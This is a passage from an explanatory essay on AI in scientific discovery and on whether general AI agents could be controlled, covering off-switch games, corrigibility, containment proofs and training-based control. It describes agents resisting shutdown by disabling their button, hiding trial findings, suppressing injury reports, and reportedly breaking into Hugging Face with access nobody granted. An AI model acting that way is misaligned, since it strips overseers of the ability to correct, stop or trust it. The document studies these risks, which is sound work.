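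### A sepsis alarm that missed most cases

Narrow tools can also perform poorly. Epic, which supplies electronic health records to hundreds of American hospitals, sold a model that uses a patient's vital signs, test results and other records to calculate a risk score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model missed 67 percent of the sepsis cases and raised an alarm in 18 percent of all stays. Only about one alarm in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

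Many hospitals were using the model before anyone outside the company had published a test on this scale. It could have wasted doctors' time, or harmed patients if doctors had relied on it. But if a hospital decides such a model is useless, its staff can ignore the alarms or switch it off, and the model does nothing to stop them.

### Google's co-scientist

In February 2025, Google introduced its AI co-scientist, a system built on its general-purpose Gemini models. After a scientist enters a research goal, some parts of the system propose hypotheses and others criticise and rank them. The scientist then gets a list of the highest-ranked ideas with suggested experiments. Google calls the parts agents, but the whole system is closer to a general-purpose tool, because scientists choose the question, decide which ideas to test and run the experiments.

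In one test, the co-scientist suggested existing drugs that might work against a form of leukaemia. Experts chose some of them, and several slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in the laboratory, though many compounds that do this never help a patient.

A more famous result came from José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London, who had spent years finding out how certain pieces of viral DNA spread among many species of bacteria. Before publishing the answer, they put the question to the co-scientist. Within two days, its top suggestion was the answer they had confirmed, that the DNA uses tails taken from different viruses. However, the system had a 2023 paper in which the team had already described the DNA taking tails. Combining that finding with other published work was useful, but a smaller step than the years of laboratory work that proved the answer.

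### The enzyme system credited to Claude

Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) that agents running its Claude model, "with only high-level direction from our scientists", had discovered a group of genes in viruses that infect bacteria. The group includes a gene for an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, and next to it is a row of evenly spaced repeats. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

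The scientists had asked for new systems containing this kind of enzyme and supplied a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. According to *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026), the agents then worked for 21.5 hours without human input, planning tasks, reviewing one another's work and adding tasks as they went. They filed 19 reports for people to review. The discovery came from a side investigation, in which an agent reading raw DNA wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". The agent counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature.

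People did the laboratory work and found that the virus turns the repeats into a set of short RNAs. They have not shown that the enzyme is active, and nobody knows what the system does. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the finding "preliminary".

Within days, a biologist disputed the credit. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished research described "essentially the same finding". His group had studied the system for four years and had shared its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). In the CNN interview that Scripps News carried, Mestre said he couldn't show that Anthropic had taken his work. He thought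 the model might have learned from it in training, but found it more plausible that people had contributed much more knowledge and direction than the announcement suggested.

The biochemist Ilya Finkelstein offers some support for the second explanation. He says four of the six people who wrote the paper are senior molecular biologists. Experts like these know which enzymes are worth asking about and which of 19 reports to follow up in the laboratory. Separate groups also often make the same discovery. Amodei said a team at Stanford had independently described a comparable but distinct system. Without a record of the model's training data and everything the scientists told it, outsiders can't tell how much of the discovery to credit to the agents.

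### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts covering 372 groups of related results, which an unreleased model had largely produced. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive chatbot service.

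About 42 percent of the main results came with a proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Lean is a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. This catches errors of logic, but people still have to confirm that the statement proved is the one mathematicians care about. People have to check the other results by reading them. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most to be right or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

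Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an OpenAI audit with finding the error, while Infobae credits outside experts. An independent panel of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release hasn't endorsed the results.

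Some of the papers are also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who couldn't follow the paper on one of his favourite problems and, as a journal editor, would have rejected it. If nobody can understand a proof, mathematicians may learn that a statement is true without learning much else from the proof.

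OpenAI's staff ran the evaluation and chose which results to publish. But several mathematicians suspect that the model came up with some of the questions itself, because they seemed too specialised for anyone at the company to have thought of. OpenAI did not publish its prompts, so how much of the work people did is unclear here too. Still, the proofs checked in Lean are much stronger evidence than an enzyme system with no known function that a general model can do original research.

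### Which results needed a general agent

The table leaves out the sepsis model because it did not deliver the benefit it promised.

| Result | What people did | Did it need generality? | Did it need autonomy? | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Collected decades of data | No | No | Blind contest |
| MASAI | Read every mammogram | No | No | Large randomised trial |
| Rentosertib | Made and tested the drug | No | No | Small randomised trial |
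| Co-scientist | Set the goals, chose ideas, ran experiments | Yes | Very little | Laboratory tests |
| Enzyme system | Set the brief, ran experiments | Probably | It saved time | Early laboratory tests |
| Mathematics | Chose most or all of the problems | Unclear | Probably very little | Lean proofs for some results |

Only the narrow systems have results from patients, but people have had years to test AlphaFold's predictions and rentosertib, and only weeks to test the enzyme. A promising gene-editing system discovered in 2026 could not have cured anyone yet, regardless of who or what discovered it.

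Generality was most useful when the answer depended on knowledge from several sources. The co-scientist had to connect papers on different parts of biology. In the enzyme search, existing programs that look for CRISPR arrays could have found the repeats, but only if somebody had thought to run one on the DNA next to that gene. The agent noticed the pattern without being told to look for it, an ability that is hard to build into a narrow tool.

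Mathematics is a less obvious case. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, trained specifically to prove statements in Lean, solved three problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI's model has apparently gone much further, but nobody knows how far a specialised system would get with the same computing power.

Results that needed autonomy are harder to find. Anthropic's agents searched for enzymes in 949 sessions. Reviewing each session for ten minutes would have taken a biologist 158 hours, or about four working weeks. That is a lot of time, but the laboratory work needed to understand the system will probably take much longer. The agents were searching a database, so they also needed far less freedom than the drug agent with its budget and email account.

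Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes another project with little human involvement. Claude models designed proteins to attach to 15 targets. Over 20 percent of the designs worked, with rates from 0 to 90 percent depending on the target. Anthropic expects the method to do better if expert designers guide it, so working autonomously saved labour but may have made the designs slightly worse.

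A shortage of labour can still hold science back. If biologists ran a thousand searches like the one for enzymes each year, the same ten-minute reviews would occupy about 80 people full-time. Jonah Cool of Anthropic makes this kind of case for agents in Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026). He contrasts AlphaFold, which solved one great problem, with agents that take over slow analysis and coordination in many laboratories.

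### What waiting would cost patients

The opposing view is that general AI would bring cures so much sooner that refusing to build it would lead to a great many deaths. Amodei argued in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He meant systems that do everything a biologist does, including designing experiments and inventing methods, and he considered data analysis only a small part of that work. In September 2026, he told the UN Security Council to expect "profound progress in the near future" on ancient diseases, although he had just called for slower AI development because of the risks.

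Bostrom made a more personal version of the argument in a 2026 working paper. He compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive today will die without much better medicine. A person with such a condition might reasonably accept a substantial risk.

The harm of waiting for general agents depends heavily on how much they would help, as two invented examples show. Suppose general agents would bring forward by five years a treatment that prevents a tenth of cancer deaths. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, so waiting would mean 5 million more deaths. With 8 billion people alive, a 0.06 percent chance of extinction would cause as many deaths on average. Now suppose agents would halve deaths from all causes ten years sooner. About 60 million people die each year, so waiting would mean 300 million more deaths, as many as an extinction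 risk of nearly 4 percent would cause on average.

These comparisons count only people alive today, and anyone who also counts future generations would accept a much longer delay. They also assume that waiting would remove the risk. If agents built ten years later were just as dangerous, patients would have waited for nothing. Carlsmith's estimate of over 10 percent is higher than both break-even figures, but it covers disempowerment as well as extinction, and waiting might remove only part of that risk.

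Drug development gives some reason to think the delay would be modest. Insilico's narrow tools apparently cut the time to find a candidate to 18 months, down from three to five years. An agent that found one instantly would save only another 18 months, and the drug would still have to go through the same years of trials.

About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never win approval, so choosing better drugs could matter more than finding them faster. If an AI system could double the share that succeed, companies would get the same number of new medicines from half as many trials. A narrow model might manage this for toxicity, where there are plenty of past results to learn from. It would probably help less with a disease like Alzheimer's, because scientists still disagree about the cause and have no equivalent of the 170,000 protein structures that AlphaFold learned from. The case for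 general AI is strongest for diseases like this, but so far it rests on forecasts.

Aguirre answers that tools can transform medicine while people stay in control. He also leaves room to build more independent systems later, if humanity as a whole decides to and scientists have learned how to do it safely. His proposal is less restrictive than allowing only narrow AI, because his three-property test would permit general systems with little autonomy. Scientists could keep the co-scientist, and probably a model that answered mathematical questions. Banning everything except narrow AI would take these away too, so patients would lose more, even though the danger comes mainly from agents.

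### Viruses designed by a narrow model

In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that Evo, a narrow model, had designed complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Evo had learned from the DNA of many organisms, much as a language model learns from text. The researchers built and tested about 300 of the genomes, and 16 produced working viruses.

These viruses can't infect people, and some might eventually treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. Evo's developers also excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its original training data. But a model that helps design one kind of biological system may help design another, and someone could misuse a specialised biology model to help make something dangerous. Precautions include limiting what a model learns, controlling who can use the most capable models, and having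 companies that make DNA check their orders. Some proposals would also require a licence for risky narrow systems.

The possible harm is very large, and a model's narrowness doesn't limit it, but this danger differs from the one in premises 2 to 5. Evo returns a sequence and stops. For anything to happen, a person has to want the sequence, ask for it, have the skill and equipment to make it, and decide how to use it. If that person changes their mind, the project ends, because the model has no plan of its own. The same was true of the drug-design model that researchers rewarded for toxicity in 2022.

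The break-in at Hugging Face was different because nobody had asked the agents to attack the company, and people had to discover the attack before they could stop it. Keeping models away from malicious users would not have prevented it, because the user was OpenAI. Likewise, training an agent to care about people would do little to protect them from someone who used a narrow model to hurt them.

An agent could also take that person's place. If the drug agent had access to a biology model such as Evo and to a laboratory that accepted its orders, it could get a sequence from the model and have the laboratory make it, even if no person wanted the result. Evo would still be a narrow tool, but whether anyone got hurt would depend on the agent's goals.

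## Whether a general intelligence could be controlled

If people can't rely on an agent to have good goals, they need to be able to direct and stop it. Tegmark and Yampolskiy think nobody could do this with a superintelligence. Others see control as a difficult engineering problem, and a few think current training methods already solve most of it. Part of the disagreement is about what control means.

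### What it means to be in control

In *Control Inversion* (2025), Aguirre says that people have meaningful control over an AI system only if they can understand what it is doing, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. People with only some of these abilities can have much less control than they think. If the drug company could shut its agent down but couldn't follow its reasoning, the directors might not learn about the hidden liver damage until patients fell ill.

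*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals that wouldn't come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. To be in control, a person or group must be able to choose and revise goals, and must have a working cycle of observing, deciding and acting. They also need enough resources and flexibility to deal with obstacles, and any people or systems working for them must have compatible goals.

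By this definition, people can lose control to systems far below superintelligence, even if the AI doesn't gain any. Chin and colleagues describe a 2026 promotion by Starbucks in South Korea for a tumbler it called a "tank". The promotion launched on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that many people took as mockery of the country's democracy movement. An AI tool had reportedly suggested the slogan. Seven people reportedly took part in a four-stage approval process, some without opening the attachments, and somebody apparently added the slogan later without submitting it for approval. The company faced a boycott and dismissed its chief executive.

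Starbucks could have rejected the tool's suggestion or switched the tool off, so it had much of the control that Aguirre asks for. Starbucks still lost control of its advertising. In contrast, people could in principle get what they want with help from an AI they couldn't direct, if it had the same goals.

Chin and colleagues think people should aim to make failures recoverable, because they can't prevent every failure. The Titanic, for example, could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, but the iceberg opened five. This is good advice for dealing with unreliable software, but it is less helpful against an agent that, unlike the water, is working to prevent the recovery. Chin and colleagues acknowledge that an AI able to undermine human oversight completely is a different problem from the one their approach addresses.

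### Aguirre's three arguments

Aguirre first argues that trying to control a general intelligence would put people in conflict with something faster, more strategic and more capable than they are, and that they would lose no matter what restrictions they initially imposed. This argument depends on premises 2 and 3, since an agent that accepted correction would not be in conflict with the people controlling it.

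His second argument applies even if the AI's goals are perfectly good. He imagines a company whose chief executive experiences time at one-fiftieth the speed of everyone else. While she sleeps for eight hours of her own time, her staff live through 400 hours, or ten working weeks. In one of their 40-hour weeks, she experiences 48 minutes, which is enough for fewer than five decisions if each takes her ten minutes.

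In his newsletter *Import AI 435* (2025), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, explains that the staff would then find well-meaning ways to get around her, because otherwise the company would spend nearly all its time waiting. Clark finds the analogy "quite persuasive".

The analogy of the slow executive is a persuasive argument that people couldn't supervise everything a superintelligence did. But shareholders control companies in a limited way by meeting once a year, and the executive could likewise reserve a few important decisions for herself, such as whether to build a new factory. She would then depend on her staff to recognise those decisions and describe them honestly. This might work well with a perfectly aligned AI, although people would be trusting it more than controlling it.

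Third, Aguirre thinks the circumstances in which companies are developing AI undermine whatever safeguards are available. The companies are racing each other, they save money by delegating to AI, and AI systems might spread without anyone's permission. He allows that people might be able to control a superintelligence if they built it from formally verified parts and expanded its abilities gradually, but says this would require "a near-complete reversal of current priorities and practices".

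Aguirre's case is mostly about the way companies are building AI now. The same is true of the odds Tegmark gave CBS News in *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. He put the chance of losing control in the next few decades at "way above 50%" if people allowed a "completely unfettered race to build billions of superintelligent robots". Someone could agree with that estimate and still think a slower, more careful approach would keep AI under control.

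### Yampolskiy's trade-off

Yampolskiy doubts that even a careful approach would work. One of the arguments in *On Controllability of AI* uses a passenger who tells a driverless car to stop. The car could respond in four ways:

| Kind of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place |
| Aligned | Works out that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop |
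| Delegated | Doesn't wait for an order, and stops at a gym because exercise would be good for the passenger |

Under explicit control, a self-driving car does exactly what its passenger says, which could kill him. Each of the other types of control relies more on the car's judgement, and under the last, the car is in charge. Yampolskiy concludes that people can't have both complete control and complete safety.

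The trade-off is real, but people already face it with human experts. A patient who lets a surgeon decide where to cut gives up some control but can still refuse the operation. Most people would be satisfied with a car of the second or third kind if they could always stop it.

Yampolskiy also considers the order "Disobey!" An AI that obeys this order has to disobey, and one that disobeys it has obeyed. This proves that no system can follow every possible order, but not that a system can't follow the orders people care about, such as an order to shut down.

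### A program that checks every program

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) gives the best-known impossibility proof. It shows that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether running that program on that input would harm people.

Their proof relies on the halting problem, which Alan Turing studied in 1936. A program halts if it eventually finishes. Suppose somebody had written a function called `halts` that could always tell whether a given program would finish on a given input. A programmer could then use it to write this:

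```
contrary(program):
    if halts(program, program): run forever
    otherwise: stop
```

When `contrary` runs on its own text, it runs forever if `halts` predicts that it will stop, and stops if `halts` predicts that it will run forever. The prediction is wrong either way, so no function can always predict correctly whether a program will stop.

Next, suppose somebody had written a function called `harms` that could always tell whether a program would harm people. Alfonseca and colleagues consider a program like this one:

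```
halt_then_harm(program, input):
    run program on input, sealed off from the world
    harm people
```

The second line runs only if the first one finishes, so `halt_then_harm` hurts people if the program inside it halts and is harmless if that program runs forever. Anyone with a perfect harm checker could find out whether any program halts by putting that program inside `halt_then_harm` and checking whether the result is harmful. A perfect halting checker is impossible, so a perfect harm checker is too.

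Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine could run any program a computer can run, on input as complicated as the state of the world. Anyone trying to contain it would therefore face the general problem. They add that a related result, Rice's theorem, implies that no program can always tell whether another is superintelligent, so people might not know when such a machine existed.

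### Verifying one particular system

The proof is valid, but it only rules out a checker that gives the right answer about every program. Developers could use one that sometimes gives no verdict, and run only the programs it classifies as safe. They would reject many harmless programs, but would never run a harmful one. Alfonseca and colleagues exclude this solution by definition, because they count a machine as containable only if its controls also let it act whenever it is harmless.

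One of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples shows how much people can learn about particular programs. A busy beaver is a very simple program that writes as many marks as possible before halting, and no general method can identify them all. Among programs with five internal states, the record holder halts after 47,176,870 steps. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, about 40 programs in this class remained that nobody had proved would run forever. In 2024, an online collaboration settled all the remaining five-state cases with a computer-checked proof, though the general problem is still unsolvable.

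Developers can also write a program that is easy to check, rather than accept whatever program they are given. Suppose the drug agent can order doses only through a short program that rejects anything above 10 milligrams. Without predicting what the agent will do, an engineer can prove that this program never passes on a larger dose, however intelligent the agent is.

Her proof wouldn't show that 10 milligrams was safe, or that the agent couldn't hurt patients some other way. Alfonseca and colleagues make a similar objection to formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that software meets a specification. They say it works only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that people want a superintelligence for problems that don't fit such restrictions, like epidemics and poverty.

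The practical difficulties of verification are more serious than the halting problem. Engineers spent roughly 20 person-years verifying seL4, an operating system core with fewer than 10,000 lines of code. A large language model has billions of learned numbers, and nobody knows how to write "does not harm people" as a mathematical condition on them.

The theorem also applies to ordinary software. No program can tell in every case whether a phone app will do harm, yet Alfonseca and colleagues point out that people use their phones every day with reasonable confidence. They doubt that superintelligence would be as safe in practice, but computability theory doesn't settle that. Their proof rules out a universal guarantee of safety, and doesn't estimate how likely a carefully built system is to cause harm.

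### The off-switch game

People who aren't worried about AI often say that they could just unplug it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls this a fallacy, because a superintelligence would have a strong incentive to prevent people from unplugging it. Having that incentive doesn't mean it would succeed, but it would be better if it had no such incentive.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed how an agent could have a reason to leave its off switch alone. The agent's goal is to do whatever the human wants, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to allow it.

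Suppose the agent thinks there is an 80 percent chance that an action is worth +10 to people and a 20 percent chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once gives an average of

```
0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4
```

If the agent defers to a human who never makes mistakes, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad:

```
0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8
```

Deferring is better because the human has information that the agent lacks about whether the action would be good. If she stops the agent, it avoids an action that would have been bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that such an agent never does worse by deferring to a perfectly rational human, and does strictly better if it is uncertain whether the action would turn out good or bad.

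Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, regardless of which kind of action it is. She stops some good actions and allows some bad ones:

```
0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.2 × e × (−20) = 8 − 12e
```

This is more than 4 only if e is below 1/3. If she gets more than a third of her decisions wrong, the agent estimates that ignoring her would serve people better.

The limit gets stricter as the agent becomes more confident:

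| Agent's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring | Defers if human error is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 − 12e | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5e | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% |

A system that keeps learning about people will therefore tend to defer to them less. Sometimes this is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer her an off switch. But a superintelligence might come to see adults much as we see toddlers. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same problem with an agent that is too certain of what people want and knows they are irrational.

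A fixed error rate may be too pessimistic, since people tend to be more careful when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a human who is less likely to make more serious mistakes. She would rarely allow an action worth −20, so the agent would have more reason to consult her.

The bigger limitation is the assumption, stated in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), that the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences. An indifferent agent doesn't have that objective. Suppose the drug agent values each approval at 10, whether or not the drug helps patients. Acting at once gives it 10. If it defers to a faultless human, she stops the one drug in five that is harmful, so it gets only 8 on average. The agent knows that she has better information about patients, but it has no use for that information.

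Even an agent designed to learn what people want might not obey an order to shut down. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), Ryan Carey gave examples in which the programmers misdescribed the goals that people might have. The agent then became confident in a wrong goal and no longer had a reason to obey. The off-switch game is a useful account of why a well-meaning agent should listen to people, but it doesn't show how to make an agent well-meaning.

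### Agents that accept correction

Researchers on corrigibility try to do without that assumption. A corrigible agent accepts correction and shutdown even if its other goals are wrong. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues propose that such an agent should do its normal work unless somebody presses its shutdown button, and then shut down. It should not try to prevent people from pressing the button or trick them into pressing it, and any new systems it builds should behave the same way.

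One method they examined compensates the agent for being shut down. Suppose the drug agent expects a value of 9 if it carries on and 0 if it is off, and there is a 30 percent chance that someone will press the button. Leaving the button alone gives it 0.7 × 9 = 6.3, and disabling it gives 9, so it disables the button. The designers now add 9 to its score whenever it shuts down:

```
leave the button alone:   0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × (0 + 9) = 9
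disable the button:       9
```

The agent no longer gains anything by disabling the button. If disabling it takes any effort, the agent won't bother.

An agent that is compensated for anything it loses through shutdown has no reason to protect its shutdown button. If a wire comes loose, repairing it takes effort and gains the agent nothing. The agent might also build a helper that has no button. It has no reason to prepare for shutdown either, so it might start an experiment that becomes dangerous if nobody is there to finish it. Soares and colleagues found no design that met all their requirements and left the problem open.

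The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) that agents whose preferences meet some fairly innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they must sacrifice something to do so. The more patient the agents are, the more they will sacrifice.

Thornley proposes dropping one of those conditions, that an agent must either prefer one of any two outcomes or be exactly indifferent between them. People often don't meet this condition. Someone may have no preference between becoming a nurse and becoming a carpenter, and still have none if nursing paid an extra $10 a year. If she were exactly indifferent, the extra $10 would make her prefer nursing. Thornley wants agents to lack a preference in this way between running for a short time and running for a long time, while still having preferences between outcomes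 in which they run for the same time. The coin-collecting agents that chose at random between short and long games come from this proposal.

Suppose an agent might run for one year or ten, and can pay a small cost to make ten years more likely:

| | Value if it runs for one year | Value if it runs for ten years | Chance of ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the button alone | 2 | 6 | 50% |
| Disables the button | 1 | 5 | 90% |

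An ordinary agent compares average payoffs, which are 4 if it leaves the button alone and 4.6 if it disables the button, so it disables the button. Thornley's agent compares one-year outcomes only with each other, and ten-year outcomes only with each other. Leaving the button alone is better in both cases, and the agent doesn't count the higher chance of a long run from disabling the button as a benefit.

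This behaviour is also easier to measure than good values are. Thornley's training method gives an agent a smaller reward each time it chooses the same length again, so it learns to vary its choices. Anyone can then count how often it picks each length.

However, the agent is neutral only about how long it runs. If taking over the regulator would get it more approvals in a single year, it would have as much reason to do so as any other indifferent agent. People could then use the button to stop it, so the approach is most useful against harm that they can notice in time and undo. The training could also fail to carry over to new situations, as the CoinRun agent's did, and a language model running a company would face a very different situation from an agent in a grid with a few coins.

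### Limiting power instead of intelligence

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the debate about superintelligence should focus less on how intelligent AI systems become and more on how much power people give them. Humans became powerful by using tools and institutions to change their environment, not just by having better brains, and they can use AI to become more capable too.

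They also doubt that AI will greatly exceed people at the skills a takeover would require. They predict that it won't do much better than trained people at forecasting events like elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Chin and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 debated more persuasively than humans did when it knew a few basic facts about its opponent. That casts some doubt on the prediction about persuasion, though changing someone's opinion on a political question is easier than persuading them to hand over control of a laboratory.

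Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a company wouldn't give an AI system control of anything important until it had worked reliably on less important jobs. They say a system with judgment poor enough to turn everything into paperclips would fail long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. People already control dangerous machines, and employees whose motives they don't trust, by limiting what they can do and adding safeguards in case they fail. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of directing and checking AI.

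*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that compulsory delays would slow a superintelligence down more than they slow people. Suppose a drug project needs 100 days of thinking and a permit that takes 30 days, and the two can happen at the same time. People finish in 100 days, so the permit doesn't delay them. A system that thinks a hundred times faster needs only one day of thinking, but however clever it is, it must still wait 30 days for the permit. It therefore finishes only about three times as fast as people.

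A delay like this protects people only if the agent can't get around it. According to the same paper, its own methods can't stop an agent that bypasses the rules and acts before people can respond. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used access that nobody had given them, although they had been testing hacking with the usual safeguards off.

People may also not want to keep the limits. An optimist quoted by Understanding AI expects military AI to make tactical decisions while generals keep the strategic ones. A reader objected that this assumes AI will never be better than generals at strategy. If AI were better, an army that left strategy to its generals might lose to one that let AI decide it.

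Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and that laws can require a person to stay in charge. This is a strong argument about the next few years in hospitals and power stations, which have regulators and long experience of accidents. It is weaker for AI companies, which can give a new model access to their own computers on the day they finish it. Past performance is also less reassuring for an agent that understands its situation, because an agent that intends to misuse greater access has good reason to behave well until it has that access.

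### LeCun's built-in objectives

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who for years led AI research at Meta, thinks developers can build control into a machine's design. He argues that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. He says humans have that wish because they evolved as social animals, and that orangutans are intelligent without it. He thinks engineers would make AI safe the way they made jet engines safe, by improving the design as they learned from experience.

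Yann LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes a machine with a world model, which predicts the results of its possible actions, and a cost module, which scores those results. The machine searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost. Part of the cost module is fixed, so the machine can't change it by learning. The designers could include terms that assign a very high cost to injuring anyone or ignoring an order to stop.

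When developers train a language model by rewarding good behaviour, they have to guess what it has learned. LeCun's machine would have an advantage because it would use its objectives every time it made a plan. LeCun thinks current language models can't be made controllable in this way, so his optimism is about machines that companies mostly haven't built yet.

However, Omohundro's hypothetical chess robot had a reason to resist being switched off even without a drive to dominate. LeCun replies that only a foolish designer would leave out of the machine's objective the terms that make it defer to people.

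Those terms are hard to write. Suppose the drug agent's cost goes up by 1,000 for every serious injury it predicts and down by 1 for every approval. If a drug damages the liver after five years and the world model predicts only three years ahead, the agent predicts no injuries and goes ahead. If the designers count reported injuries instead, the agent can lower its cost by discouraging reports. In both cases the fixed part of the cost works as designed, but it uses a wrong prediction or measurement. Engineers could find and correct many such mistakes through testing, as LeCun expects, so long as the early ones aren't disastrous.

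### Training as a form of control

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made the most optimistic case in *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023). They argue that people manage to influence one another quite well under much worse conditions than AI developers face. A parent can talk to, reward and punish a child, but can't see inside the child's brain or adjust its connections. AI developers can read every number in a model and change it directly, as they do throughout training.

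Developers can also experiment in ways that no parent or government could. They can put the same model in thousands of situations, return it to an earlier state if something goes wrong, and compare versions trained differently. If the drug agent hid a finding in one of a thousand simulated trials, developers could retrain it and rerun them all.

Belrose and Pope add that human values are probably easy to learn. Children pick up basic morality early, and language models have already learned a lot about human norms. A model should therefore learn what people value before it is capable enough to be dangerous. Belrose and Pope put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1 percent.

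Critics reply that developers can see every number in a model without understanding it. A developer can read the billions of numbers that make up the drug agent and still not know why it left a result out of its report. Researchers can find some of what a model represents, as they did with its utilities, but they can't yet reliably determine its goals.

Training can also change more than developers intend. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model on examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including saying that AI should enslave humans. This supports Belrose and Pope's claim that training strongly affects a model's character. But the researchers hadn't intended that effect, and a developer who didn't ask the right questions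 afterwards would have missed it.

Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, one of the main methods Belrose and Pope rely on, but he is now much less confident than they are. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, describe models that pursue high scores and sometimes cheat more cleverly when penalized for cheating. They say none of the proposed fixes is dependable yet. Christiano thinks the chance of a takeover would be about 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, and he hopes they will be more careful.

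Recent experience supports part of each view. Companies have trained models that are helpful and polite in nearly all of their conversations, which shows that training gives developers some control. But training also rewarded the habits that led OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face. Belrose and Pope are right that developers have far more influence over a model than parents have over a child. But developers still have to recognise bad behaviour before they can train it away, and this gets harder as models take on work that people can't easily check.

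### Who would be in control

Belrose and Pope don't think it is evidence against their view when a user talks a chatbot into breaking its developer's rules. They say the AI is still under human control because it is doing what the user wants. That may be true, but the user might want help with a crime.

In *Misalignment or Misuse?* (2025), the philosophers Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung argue that aligning AGI involves a trade-off, because a misaligned AGI could cause a catastrophe and an aligned one could help people cause one. A dictator has little use for an army of machines that might ignore his orders. If researchers make the machines obey reliably, they remove the danger of misalignment but also make the army more useful to him.

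To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a badly aligned AGI has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by itself and a 1 percent chance of helping someone else cause one. Better alignment reduces the first risk to 2 percent but raises the second to 6 percent. If the two can't both happen, the total risk falls from 11 to 8 percent, so the work was worth doing. But misuse is now the larger danger, and further work on obedience wouldn't reduce it. If the risk of misuse had risen to 12 percent instead, the total would have risen to 14 percent.

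The danger also depends on how many people control the systems. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, warns that companies that did control superintelligence would have created "the most intense concentration of power in human history", according to CBS News. Giving everyone access would create a different problem. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) thinks the basic danger is the power superintelligence would give people, since it would make dangerous technologies easier to build. He worries that people who find a rogue AI implausible dismiss the whole risk, and that some alignment research speeds up dangerous abilities.

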